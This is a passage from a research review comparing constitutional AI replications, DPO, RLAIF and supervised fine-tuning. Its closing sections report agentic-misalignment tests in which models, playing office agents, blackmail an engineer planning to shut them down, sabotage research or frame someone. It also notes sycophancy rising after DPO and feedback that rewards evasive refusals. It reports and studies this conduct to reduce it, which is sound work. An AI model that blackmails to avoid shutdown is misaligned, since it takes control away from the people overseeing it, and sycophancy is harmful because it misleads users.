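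Revision pairs mostly repeat what the model learned in the supervised stage. They add the harmful draft as a negative example, but a model that has learned to imitate the revisions should seldom write anything like that draft. The model also cannot learn from these pairs which of two polite refusals is better, or learn to avoid a fault that the revisions share. Because nobody judges the pairs, a failed revision still counts as the preferred response. Hugging Face found that the critique sometimes missed a clear conflict with the principles.

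The mathematics of DPO makes this weakness easier to see. DPO gives each answer an implicit reward,

reward = β × log(π / π₀),

where π is the answer's probability under the model in training and π₀ its probability under the starting model. Training widens the margin between the better answer's reward and the worse one's. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 means that the odds of the better answer over the worse one have grown by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. A model can reach that margin by making the harmful draft 22,000 times less likely, even if it had almost no chance of writing the draft in the first place.

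Training can also produce a large margin without changing behaviour when the good answer starts out very unlikely. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) reported such a case in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, with a Brazilian-Portuguese model of 1.7 billion parameters. They used no constitution, but their pairs resembled Hugging Face's, with a good refusal as the better answer and the model's own harmful reply as the worse one. After DPO, the model reached a margin of 1.03 and ranked nearly every training pair correctly, but it refused none of 16 held-out harmful prompts.

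The reward of the preferred refusals had risen by 0.85, which at β = 0.1 makes each refusal about 4,900 times as likely. Spread evenly over a refusal of 50 tokens, that increase makes each token only about 19% more likely. A 1% chance of opening with the first word of a refusal would rise to about 1.2%, and the model would still comply almost every time. These last figures are illustrative, but they agree with Menezes and colleagues' explanation that the first word determines whether the model refuses, while the margin measures whole texts.

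Supervised training on refusals, mixed with helpful answers and general data, did work. After this training, the second-generation model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts, up from roughly 1% to 3%, and wrongly refused 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. This supports putting a supervised stage first, at least when the model initially complies with nearly everything. The DPO runs were short, though, and longer training or a higher learning rate might have had more effect. Small amounts of data may cause the same failure, as in bledden's hobby run, described in *Constitutional AI from Base Models*, which used 42 revision pairs.

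D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of pair directly in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 32,000 prompts. In one dataset, GPT-4-turbo chose between two of the model's own answers. In another, it revised one of the model's answers, and the revision counted as the winner. The researchers trained on each dataset with DPO and with their own method, APO-zero. They measured general ability on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the improvement in percentage points at the best of 18 checkpoints.

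| Training method | Pairs | June 2024 version | August 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Two samples, judged | 4.00 | 5.20 |
| DPO | Sample and its revision | 0.55 | 5.05 |
| APO-zero | Two samples, judged | 4.65 | 5.35 |
| APO-zero | Sample and its revision | 7.65 | 5.95 |

With DPO, judged samples did better than revisions on the June version and about equally well on the August one. With APO-zero, revisions did better on both. DPO only has to widen the gap between the two answers, and it can do so while making both less likely, whereas APO-zero explicitly raises the probability of the winning answer and lowers that of the losing one. This difference matters more for revision pairs, because the model would naturally write the losing answer but not the winning one.

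Hugging Face therefore combined revision pairs with the method that worked less well with them in this test. The result may not apply to harmlessness. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues asked for small improvements that kept most of an answer, so the two answers in a pair differed mainly in quality, whereas a constitutional revision of advice on theft usually discards all of the advice. When the researchers instead paired the model's answer with one that GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch, DPO made the model worse, by 5 points on the June version even at its best checkpoint. They thought the answers in such pairs differ in too many irrelevant ways.

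### Repeated endings in Llama 3-8B

*Constitution or Collapse?* followed the 2022 design more closely. Xue Zhang at Stanford first taught the pretrained Llama 3-8B to follow instructions, then had it answer red-team prompts, critique its answers and revise them. Zhang fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 final revisions. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two new answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o used a principle to choose the less harmful one. Zhang then trained the model on 5,000 of these comparisons with DPO to produce the final version.

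Zhang compared the final model with the instruction-tuned model from before any constitutional training. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, fell from 71% to 42%, and the average MT-Bench score fell from 6.05 to 5.46. Zhang did not score the model after the supervised stage, so we can't tell how much each stage contributed to the 29-point gain in safety or to the loss of helpfulness.

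Most of that loss came in the second turn of the conversations, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28, compared with a drop from 6.84 to 6.63 in the first. The training data may explain the loss. Zhang describes fine-tuning on revisions alone, and the comparisons also covered only harmful prompts, so neither stage rewarded ordinary help. Anthropic and Hugging Face had both mixed in helpful conversations. Zhang suggested that the model was declining some toxic questions, but this is less likely because the benchmark consists of ordinary tasks.

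One printed comparison suggests the AI feedback may have rewarded evasion as well. The prompt was a question about the most effective bank robbers in history. One answer declined on the odd ground that the question would take an immense amount of research, and the other said robbery is a serious crime and should not be celebrated. GPT-4o chose the first. The only criterion in the principle was which answer was less harmful in terms of toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias, so there was no credit for explaining an objection.

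The final model also had a fault that neither score measures. It ended some answers with repeated polite closing lines, such as wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced this to the supervised stage, where many revisions contained strings of repeated emojis. The model had apparently learned to repeat from these and extended the repetition to whole sentences.

Zhang called this model collapse, which is the degeneration of models trained on model-generated text, especially over several rounds. Here a single round was enough, and the cause looks more like imitation of a specific flaw. The second stage was poorly suited to correct the repetition, because GPT-4o was comparing answers for harmfulness, and if both answers in a pair end in repetition, the choice between them contains no information about it.

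One model of one size cannot establish the paper's broader conclusion that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, and Hugging Face reported no such collapse in a slightly smaller model. Hugging Face had a capable instruction-tuned model write the revisions and used worked examples to keep out stray phrases. It also warned that small models in particular need careful prompting or cleaning of their output. Poor revisions therefore seem a better explanation for the collapse than the number of parameters, although a small model is more likely to write them.

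In a later project report for a Stanford course, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Zhang tested cleaning the data as a remedy. GPT-4o-mini removed repeated sentences, emojis and broken endings from the revisions before fine-tuning, and then from the fine-tuned model's answers before GPT-4o compared them. Zhang instructed GPT-4o-mini to preserve the meaning of each answer and never to make a refusal weaker or stronger. The second cleaning matters because a model trained on clean revisions may still produce some repetition, which DPO could then reinforce.

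Training ran smoothly on the cleaned data. The DPO margin grew from 0.02 to 0.38, and the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly rose from 32% to 68%. The low starting figure is probably an artefact, because DPO measures rewards against the starting model, so every pair begins as a tie. Zhang concluded that cleaning had prevented the collapse, but the only evidence is training curves. According to the report itself, these curves match the healthy portion of the curves from the earlier run, which ended in a model that repeated itself. Training curves can also look excellent while the model's answers stay the same, as happened with the Portuguese model.

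The report proposes running MT-Bench, a set of harmful prompts and a count of repeated phrases on both the supervised model and the final one, which would separate the effects of the two stages and check for collapse. Zhang prepared the code and released both models but did not run the evaluation.

### Which small models can revise their answers

Small models of similar size differ widely in how well they revise. Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, gave 90 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first suppressed each model's refusals by removing a single direction from its internal activity, a technique called abliteration. Each model then answered, critiqued its answer and rewrote it once. The study involved no constitutional training, so it is evidence only about the quality of the data a supervised stage would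 use.

The two models built on Llama 3.1-8B improved most. The better of them, which had also learned written reasoning from the larger model DeepSeek-R1, removed all harmful content in several of the six categories. The ordinary Llama model often identified the problem but then added a warning instead of removing the harmful content. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B improved little. They often failed to identify an answer as harmful, and in some critiques they suggested ways to improve the harmful answer.

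A supervised stage would train these faults into the model, but the reinforcement-learning stage might be less vulnerable. After abliteration, Qwen almost always answered "no" when asked whether an act was wrong, and its score on a test of everyday morality fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing. But it still scored about 68% to 88%, depending on the category, on multiple-choice safety questions. Chacón Menke and Phan concluded that the model retained knowledge about harm that it failed to apply in open-ended critiques.

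Anthropic's feedback model also answered multiple-choice questions, so a small model that writes useless critiques might still be able to judge between two answers. Nobody tested this by training a model on Qwen's choices. Abliteration also complicates the comparison, because it damaged Qwen's general abilities much more than Llama's. Without abliteration, Qwen might write better critiques but would also refuse more of the initial prompts.

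### Replications that score both stages

More recent work has measured the supervised stage separately, though in pipelines that differ more from the original. Some replications still don't measure it separately. For example, in *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B with critiques, revisions and DPO to compare two constitutions.

*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It turned the principles of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into 167 questions about an answer. In the supervised stage, the model learned from 500 examples to write a draft, reflect on it and then revise it. The second stage used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to the same prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. The uncensored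 starting model judged the answers, so the reward did not depend on a larger judge, although stronger models had helped write the questions.

The reward for an answer was the lower of its harmlessness score and its average score on the three principles, so a harmful answer got a low reward even if it was useful. The model also received a large bonus when its revision scored higher than its draft. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

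| Benchmark | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 91.2 | 80.6 | 34.5 |
| JailbreakBench | 81.3 | 76.3 | 36.7 |
| ALERT | 40.9 | 61.2 | 15.3 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 85.0 | 67.3 | 13.0 |
| StrongREJECT | 78.3 | 75.3 | 26.9 |
| SORRY-Bench | 63.6 | 72.3 | 30.5 |

In this replication, nearly all of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, the opposite of Hugging Face's result. But the supervised stage used only 500 examples, compared with about 21,000 revisions at Hugging Face and more than 700,000 at Anthropic. The examples were meant to teach the format rather than make the model safe, and they included the unsafe drafts as text to imitate. The model got worse on two benchmarks after this stage. The scoring may have contributed, because the researchers counted a response from the final model as harmful if it lacked a revision, and they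 may have applied the same rule to the supervised model.

The experiment suggests that reinforcement learning can work after weak supervised preparation, but it is weaker evidence that supervised training contributes little. GRPO also did better than DPO over the same number of steps. Dineen and colleagues trained the same uncensored model with DPO, using answers from Meta's safety-tuned Llama as the preferred ones and the uncensored model's answers as the rejected ones. Over the six benchmarks, weighted by size, attack success was 34.9% after 100 steps of DPO and 18.7% after 100 steps of GRPO. DPO needed 800 steps to reach 18.4%. However, a GRPO step takes much more computation, since the model writes five responses to each prompt and the judge applies the list of questions to the drafts and revisions.

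A stronger supervised stage leads to a more even division of the gains between the two stages. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to critique and revise their answers under whatever principles appear in the prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the critiques and revisions for the supervised examples, and the second stage again used GRPO. The researchers compared answers from each version of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model with those from the untrained model, which received the same principles. A language model judged which answer followed the principles better.

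The supervised model won 78.2% of these comparisons, and the model with both stages won 94.7%. On the Elo scale these are leads of about 220 and 500 points, so reinforcement learning added slightly more than the supervised stage had. Part of that gain may have come from the stronger model that judged answers during GRPO. When the untrained Tulu model judged instead, the win rate was 89.2%, a lead of about 370 points, so reinforcement learning improved on the supervised model even without a stronger judge.

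These scores measure how well the model's answers follow principles it never saw in training, rather than how harmless training made it. With no principles in the prompt, 7.5% of the direct harmful requests in a standard test succeeded against the model both before and after the full training. Bell and colleagues also ran the 2022 pipeline, with AI feedback, a reward model and reinforcement learning, on the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3. Among these replications, that is the closest open match to Anthropic's second stage, but they used the finished model only as a baseline and published no score for its supervised stage.

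## Later studies of AI feedback against supervised fine-tuning

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 tested AI feedback without a constitution in ordinary assistant training and reached different conclusions. Google researchers found clear gains over supervised fine-tuning. A team at Tencent found that raters preferred answers from the model trained with AI feedback, even though more of them were wrong. Researchers at Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute found that a better supervised stage could improve a model as much as AI feedback did.

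### Google's test with human raters

Lee and colleagues trained small PaLM 2 models on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they trained one model on human comparisons and another on comparisons made by the much larger PaLM 2 Large. Both started reinforcement learning from the same supervised model, which was also the SFT baseline. The human comparisons for dialogue came from Anthropic's April 2022 project.

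Human raters then judged about 2,000 sets of answers, with three raters for each set. For summarization and helpfulness, they ranked the answers from best to worst. For harmlessness, they marked each answer separately as harmful or harmless, because many were equally safe and so hard to rank.

The raters judged 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT. They also preferred RLAIF to SFT 63% of the time on helpful dialogue and 71% on summaries. RLHF did about as well as RLAIF on both tasks.

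The models trained with reinforcement learning wrote longer answers, which people may favour for their length alone. RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters and SFT summaries 132. To correct for this, Lee and colleagues fitted a model that predicts which answer people preferred from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to calculate the expected win rate for answers of equal length.

| Result | Unadjusted | Adjusted for length |
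|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to SFT, summaries | 71% | 59% |
| RLHF preferred to SFT, summaries | 73% | 61% |
| RLAIF with a same-size feedback model preferred to SFT, summaries | 68% | 59% |
| RLAIF preferred to SFT, helpful dialogue | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF preferred to SFT, helpful dialogue | 64% | 61% |
| Harmless answers, SFT | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless answers, RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless answers, RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

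Correcting for length removed more than half of the advantage on summaries but slightly increased the advantage on harmlessness. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither RLHF nor RLAIF meaningfully beat SFT after the same correction.

The feedback model did not need to be larger than the model being trained. When a PaLM 2 model of the same size judged the summaries, raters still preferred the result to SFT 68% of the time. In a stricter test on helpful dialogue, one model was both the starting model and the feedback model. It rated its own answers directly during reinforcement learning, and raters preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time.

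These results are weak evidence of what reinforcement learning adds to the supervised stage of constitutional AI, because the SFT baseline for dialogue was an ordinary instruction-tuned PaLM 2 model not trained on constitutional revisions. A model trained on such revisions would probably start above 64%, leaving less room for improvement.

The 88% may also include evasive answers. Lee and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, so the harmlessness model got no reward for being helpful, and a flat refusal would count as harmless. But evasion should have helped the RLHF model too, since its harmlessness data came from the period when Anthropic's crowdworkers probably rewarded evasive answers. RLAIF's lead over RLHF therefore supports the 2022 result, where the instruction to prefer non-evasive answers had complicated the comparison.

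### More wins but fewer satisfactory answers

Li, Xiao and colleagues (*HRLAIF*, 2024) found that AI feedback can make answers both more appealing and less correct. The Tencent team started with a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, already fine-tuned on answers from GPT models. GPT-3.5 compared answers to 18,500 prompts, and the team used its choices to train a preference model for PPO.

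About 20 reviewers judged the results on 240 Chinese prompts in 12 categories. They chose the better answer in each pair and also marked whether each answer was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and useful.

| Model | Preferred to the SFT model | Satisfactory answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50% | 62.92% |
| Basic RLAIF, middle of training | 58.13% | 58.33% |
| Basic RLAIF, late in training | 54.37% | 54.58% |
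| HRLAIF | 56.87% | 65.00% |

Basic RLAIF won more comparisons than the SFT model, but its satisfaction rate fell by 4.58 percentage points, from 151 satisfactory answers to 140. That drop could be chance, but the average score on four standard benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding also fell during the same run, from 47.26 to 39.42, which makes chance less likely.

GPT-3.5's labels explain most of this. Reviewers checked 500 of its comparisons in each main category and found that it picked the better answer 78% of the time on open questions, 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions. When it could not identify the right answer, it tended to choose the more detailed and better-presented one. Reinforcement learning then trained the model to add detail, including false detail.

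For HRLAIF, the improved version of the method, the researchers gave the feedback model the correct answers to the mathematics and multiple-choice questions, which raised its accuracy in both categories to at least 80%. They also added 1,000 pairs in which the model had rewritten its own harmful answers. The final satisfaction rate was slightly higher than the SFT model's.

Harmlessness improved even under basic RLAIF. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, the share of toxic answers fell from 1.84% to 0.76%. Recognising an insult is easier for a feedback model than judging a mathematical answer, which usually requires working it out.

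GPT-3.5 is outdated, and current models would make far fewer mistakes on these questions, but the same problem can still arise when a question is too hard for the feedback model. Anthropic largely avoided it in 2022 by using AI feedback only for harmlessness and having crowdworkers judge helpfulness.

### A stronger teacher instead of AI feedback

Sharma and colleagues suspected that AI feedback looked useful because it followed weak supervised training. Popular fine-tuning datasets contained answers from GPT-3.5, while the feedback often came from GPT-4. The feedback stage may then help simply because it is the first time the model learns from GPT-4.

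To test this, the researchers took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a public dataset that already included answers from GPT-3.5, and collected new answers from GPT-4 and Claude. In the two-stage version, they first trained a pretrained model with SFT on a teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, GPT-4 or Claude chose between two answers, and the researchers trained the model on these choices with DPO. The other version used only SFT, on a teacher's answers to all the prompts.

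Using only a small share of the prompts for SFT did not seriously hurt its performance. In a preliminary test with Llama 7B, SFT on 10% of the prompts worked almost as well as SFT on all of them. The researchers repeated the main comparison with models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

The researchers measured performance with AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. A language model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-3 model, and the score is the share of comparisons won. The researchers used the same model to provide the training feedback and to judge the answers, and gave it the same instructions in both roles. This should have favoured the two-stage version, which was trained directly on that model's preferences.

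When GPT-3.5 was the teacher for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), adding a second stage of training on AI feedback from GPT-4 or Claude substantially improved nearly every model, often by more than 10 percentage points. But SFT alone, on answers from GPT-4 or Claude, matched or beat this two-stage training for every model tested. When GPT-4 was both teacher and feedback model, the second stage added little or nothing. The same was true for Llama 7B when Claude filled both roles, and SFT on all the prompts did better than the two-stage training.

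Sharma and colleagues concluded that AI feedback helps when the feedback model is stronger than the teacher. They also noted that comparing two answers can take a language model more computation than writing a new one, because it has to read both.

The way the pairs were built may have limited what the second stage could add. One answer in each pair came from the teacher and the other from the model in training, because this worked better than using two of the model's own answers. When GPT-4 was both the teacher and the judge, it was choosing between its own answer and one from a much weaker model. It probably chose its own almost every time. If so, its choices would have taught the model little beyond what SFT on the same answers did.

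### Swapped data and the 100-answer example

The researchers considered two other explanations for the weak effect of AI feedback. The first was that some base models learn little from comparisons, whatever the data. Llama 7B had gained much less from GPT-4's feedback than the other base models, so they trained it on the comparisons built from Mistral 7B's answers, and trained Mistral 7B on those built from Llama 7B's. The table gives the AlpacaEval win rates.

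| Model trained | Comparisons built from Llama's answers | Comparisons built from Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the data moved each score by 2.6 points, only slightly more than the standard error of the difference, while changing the model moved it by 23.5 points. Sharma and colleagues inferred that the base model matters more than the source of the answers in the data.

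The table only partly supports this. Mistral may already have been well ahead of Llama before DPO, so the final scores do not show which model gained more. Also, if the pairs followed the usual design, one answer in each pair came from the teacher, and the swap replaced only the other.

The second explanation was that the model's own samples were too poor to learn from. The researchers simulated this with 100 possible answers, and a weak student gained less from feedback than from imitating a better teacher.

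This fits the experiments with GPT-3.5 as the teacher, but it fits less well when GPT-4 had both roles, because those pairs did contain GPT-4's answers.

The imitating model in the simulation also gave a wider range of answers than the model trained by reinforcement learning. Sharma and colleagues pointed out that how much this hurts its score depends on the measure. One terrible answer can greatly lower an average reward, but it counts as a single loss in a win rate. Rare terrible answers matter a great deal for harmlessness, so a result based on win rates could understate the value of a second stage that removes them.

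### What this predicts for the 2022 models

Sharma and colleagues did not test constitutional AI, so applying their findings to it is an inference. In the 2022 work, the teacher and the feedback model came from the same series and were apparently of similar strength, and in the version with written reasoning, one model served as both. If the findings do apply, the second stage should have added little, but crowdworkers' comparisons put RL-CAI at least 120 Elo points above SL-CAI on harmlessness.

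The most convincing reason for the difference is that SL-CAI was about as capable as its teacher. Sharma and colleagues trained much weaker models on GPT-4's answers, and imitation brought them closer to a level they could not have reached alone. SL-CAI was the same size as the model that wrote its revisions, so many of its own answers were probably as good as the revisions. The simulation suggests that reinforcement learning can work better than imitation when the student and teacher are this close in ability.

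Lee and colleagues' strictest test supports this explanation. In that test, reinforcement learning improved a model that judged its own answers. SFT on the feedback model's answers would have meant training the model on its own output, from which it had little new to learn.

The crowdworkers' helpfulness comparisons are a weaker explanation because they do not account for the gain in harmlessness, and Lee and colleagues achieved a large gain in harmlessness using only AI labels. The comparisons may still have helped, since people may prefer better answers than the teacher wrote. Sharma and colleagues similarly suggested that RLHF succeeds because people who write answers in bulk may not match the quality they would choose as judges.

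RL-CAI also learned from fresh samples, whereas Sharma and colleagues used DPO on fixed pairs. Swamy and colleagues' favoured explanation for the success of reinforcement learning would apply here if harm is easier to judge than to avoid, which seems likely.

The replication by Bell, Zhang and colleagues comes close to testing the effect of fresh samples without a stronger judge. Reinforcement learning still improved their Tulu model when the judge was the untrained Tulu, which was much weaker than the teacher, GPT-4.1. They did not repeat this with fixed pairs, so the experiment does not show that fresh samples caused the gain.

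The task may also matter, because a better answer to an ordinary instruction often needs knowledge that a small model lacks, whereas a safer answer may only require the model to use what it already knows. However, the second stage does not always help even when the goal is harmlessness. DPO added nothing to the safety scores of Hugging Face's standard constitutional model, and in Neuwinger and colleagues' experiments SFT had already removed most of Llama's unsafe answers. By contrast, SL-CAI was only slightly more harmless than the helpful-only model, so reinforcement learning had much more left to improve.

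### Whether the AI evaluator favoured imitation

The 2022 ratings came from people, while Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 and Claude as judges. A language model may overrate models that have learned to write like it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this bias by fine-tuning one copy of Mistral 7B on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Gemini 1.5. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 then each judged both copies.

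The researchers compared each copy's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under both judges. If a copy's win rate were 60% under its teacher and 40% under the other judge, the average would be 50% and the teacher's figure would be 20% above it. The actual excess, averaged over both copies and two benchmarks, was 23.6%.

The researchers then trained Mistral on human-written answers and applied DPO, using GPT-4o or Gemini only to choose between sampled answers. The excess fell to 5.2%. A student model therefore picks up much more of a judge's style when it is trained on the judge's text than when it is trained on the judge's choices.

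This bias weakens one of Sharma and colleagues' main comparisons. The SFT model was trained on GPT-4's responses, while the two-stage model was trained on GPT-3.5's responses and then on GPT-4's preferences. GPT-4 was also the evaluator, and may have favoured the SFT model partly because its responses resembled GPT-4's own. The bias explains less of the result when GPT-4 supplied both the responses and the preferences, because both models were then trained on GPT-4's text.

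The size of the bias also varies between models. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as teachers, it was close to zero, so the figures for GPT-4o and Gemini can't be used to correct the 2024 results. Finding out how much of the advantage of SFT remains would require a new comparison with human raters.

### Gains from comparisons between weak answers

Work since 2025 has challenged the idea that the second stage needs a feedback model stronger than the teacher. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model in preference training learns from the difference between two answers, so neither has to be better than what the model can already write.

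Their simplest experiment used the number of bold headings in an answer as a stand-in for quality. Llama 3.2-3B averaged 5.9 headings per answer, and the researchers trained it on answers with fewer.

| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings in both answers | 6.1 |

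SFT moved the model towards the three headings in the examples. DPO trained it to favour more headings, and it made almost every word a heading, far more than anything in the data. The experiment shows that training on comparisons can take a model beyond its teacher, but can also exaggerate a small difference in style, as happened when Anthropic overtrained RL-CAI.

Geng and colleagues also tested the idea on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model already fine-tuned on answers from people and strong models such as GPT-4o. They used DPO to train it to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. They assumed the larger model's answers were better and did not use a judge to compare them.

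Tülu's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. The model's original preference data, in which much stronger models wrote the answers and GPT-4o judged them, had produced a score of 63.0. Relabeling the Qwen pairs with GPT-4o gave a score of 62.9, so a strong judge brought no overall benefit. SFT on Qwen answers helped only when the Qwen model was stronger than Tülu.

A simplified mathematical case shows why this can work. Suppose the student and two teachers are linear classifiers, each represented by a direction, and the perfect classifier has direction θ*. If θ_c and θ_r are the directions of the better and worse teachers, all with length 1, then

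(θ_c − θ_r) · θ* = cos(θ_c, θ*) − cos(θ_r, θ*).

The right-hand side is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second. Moving the student in the direction θ_c − θ_r therefore moves it towards θ*, even if it already outperforms both teachers. The difference also contains the teachers' errors, but in high dimensions these are usually unrelated to the student's errors. Geng and colleagues proved that the student then improves with high probability if training stops before the teachers' errors build up.

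*Olmo 3* (2025) reports the same pattern in a larger project. Further SFT on reasoning answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered the Olmo model's score on every evaluation. Using DPO to train the model to prefer those same answers over answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model produced strong gains in mathematics and coding. DPO also gave later reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers a better starting point than SFT alone did.

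### The limits of a simple quality gap

A gap between paired answers does not always help. Geng and colleagues found that Tülu got worse when trained on answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model paired with answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version. During training, Tülu became less likely to produce either answer, and the researchers suspected that it was unlearning good behaviour.

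*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested datasets that each drew on a single pair of models. Across five such pairs, DPO raised the average benchmark score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by only 0.55 points, compared with 3.18 for a mixed preference dataset. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) found that DPO on the Olmo 3 preference pairs at first made its model worse than the SFT version. The model sends each token to a few of its specialised parts, and DPO improved it only after the developers switched off the mechanisms that balance the load between those parts.

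Pairs made without a judge can also teach unwanted behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO. Training only on pairs judged by a GPT model led to less sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs labelled by model size. A feedback model can therefore be worth using even when it doesn't improve benchmark scores, and one that applies written principles gives developers more control over what the comparisons reward.

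Sharma and colleagues' practical advice still holds. A developer who fine-tunes on a weak model's answers and then adds feedback from a strong model may attribute to the feedback an improvement that better supervised data would have brought. But their explanation is too narrow, since training on comparisons between two answers can improve a model even when both answers come from weaker models.

The 2022 gain is therefore less surprising than their rule suggests. Most of the newer evidence concerns mathematics, knowledge and instruction following, and much of it comes from experiments with DPO. A direct test for constitutional AI would start from one model trained on revisions, vary the strength of the feedback model, and have people rate the resulting models for harmlessness.

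## What reinforcement learning adds or undoes after constitution-based supervised training

In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning improved on the results of the supervised stage. It could also have undone some of that training, because reinforcement learning moves a model towards whatever earns reward, and no reward covers everything the model learned earlier. Studies of constitution-trained models from 2025 and 2026 looked for both effects. In Anthropic's tests, the supervised gains lasted and combined well with reinforcement learning. In an open experiment on a smaller model, reinforcement learning strengthened some of the trained behaviour, but an improvement in honesty largely disappeared.

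### How the newer pipelines differ from the 2022 one

Anthropic has replaced its short 2022 instructions with a long constitution that describes Claude's character and values. Open experiments use shorter texts that also describe how the assistant behaves, rather than telling a judge which answer to choose.

Some developers now add a stage called synthetic document fine-tuning before supervised fine-tuning. They have a language model write thousands of documents that discuss the constitution, such as blog posts, podcast transcripts and stories, and train the new model to predict the text, as in pretraining. This teaches the new model what the constitution contains before it is trained on examples of the right conduct.

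To produce the supervised answers, a model usually writes its first answer with the constitution, or a relevant part of it, in its instructions, rather than revising a harmful draft. The developers can then delete those instructions and fine-tune on the remaining prompts and answers, so that the model learns to answer as if the instructions were still there.

Most of these studies measure misalignment and character, whereas the 2022 ratings measured harmlessness. In a typical misalignment test, the model plays an office agent that has an unethical way to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. The score is the share of runs in which the model takes the unethical option. Avoiding that option is a different skill from politely declining a harmful request, so the results can't be compared directly with RL-CAI's lead over SL-CAI.

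### Training on documents before fine-tuning

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that training a model on documents about a constitution can change what it learns from the same supervised data. They wrote two constitutions that both favoured cheeses such as cream cheese over Brie, one for affordability and the other out of loyalty to America. They trained a separate Llama 3.1-8B model on documents about each constitution, then fine-tuned both models on the same conversations about cheese. The affordability model came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the loyalty model took more pro-American political positions.

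The researchers then tried the method on agentic misalignment, using a constitution that covers self-preservation and why good ends may not justify harmful means. The fine-tuning data contained only simple, single-turn conversations.

| Training | Misalignment, Qwen2.5-32B | Misalignment, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 68% | 54% |
| SFT with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
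| Documents, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

Documents made the supervised stage much more effective, but the advantage depends on how much supervised data follows. With up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misalignment with or without the documents.

The effect is also easier to override than these results suggest. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reconstructed the method and mixed in supervised answers that contradicted the constitution. For Qwen2.5-32B, the misalignment score rose from 0.06 with no contradictory answers to 0.31 when they made up 2% of the data, and to 0.67 at 20%. At each level, the model still did better than one that had not been trained on the documents. The experiment used only supervised data, but it is a reason to test what happens when a later stage rewards behavior the constitution does not prescribe.

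Kutasov and colleagues trained Anthropic's own models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems. They had found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. They suspected that where safety training had gaps, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems act, much of it from science fiction. Training on the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% before any reinforcement learning, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

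### Advice on ethical dilemmas and the final rewrite

The most effective supervised dataset in the same project consisted of conversations in which users ask for advice on an ethical dilemma they face. In one, the security architect of a power grid asks how far automated defences should be allowed to act without human approval. In the printed answer, the assistant declines to name a threshold, explains why operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should share the decision, and suggests ways to respond faster under the current rule.

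To build the dataset, Kutasov and colleagues divided the constitution into sections and had Claude invent situations relevant to each one. Claude drafted the user's message and then improved it. Next, it wrote a first answer with instructions to follow the constitution. Finally, it read the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

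The researchers compared this dataset with others in which the AI itself faced a dilemma like those in the test. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's misalignment rate after training on each dataset, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Supervised data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| No additional data | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, keeping only answers with good conduct (30 million tokens) | 15% |
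| Similar dilemmas, with answers written under added ethical instructions (about 30 million tokens) | About 3% |
| A larger version of that set (about 85 million tokens) | About 1% |
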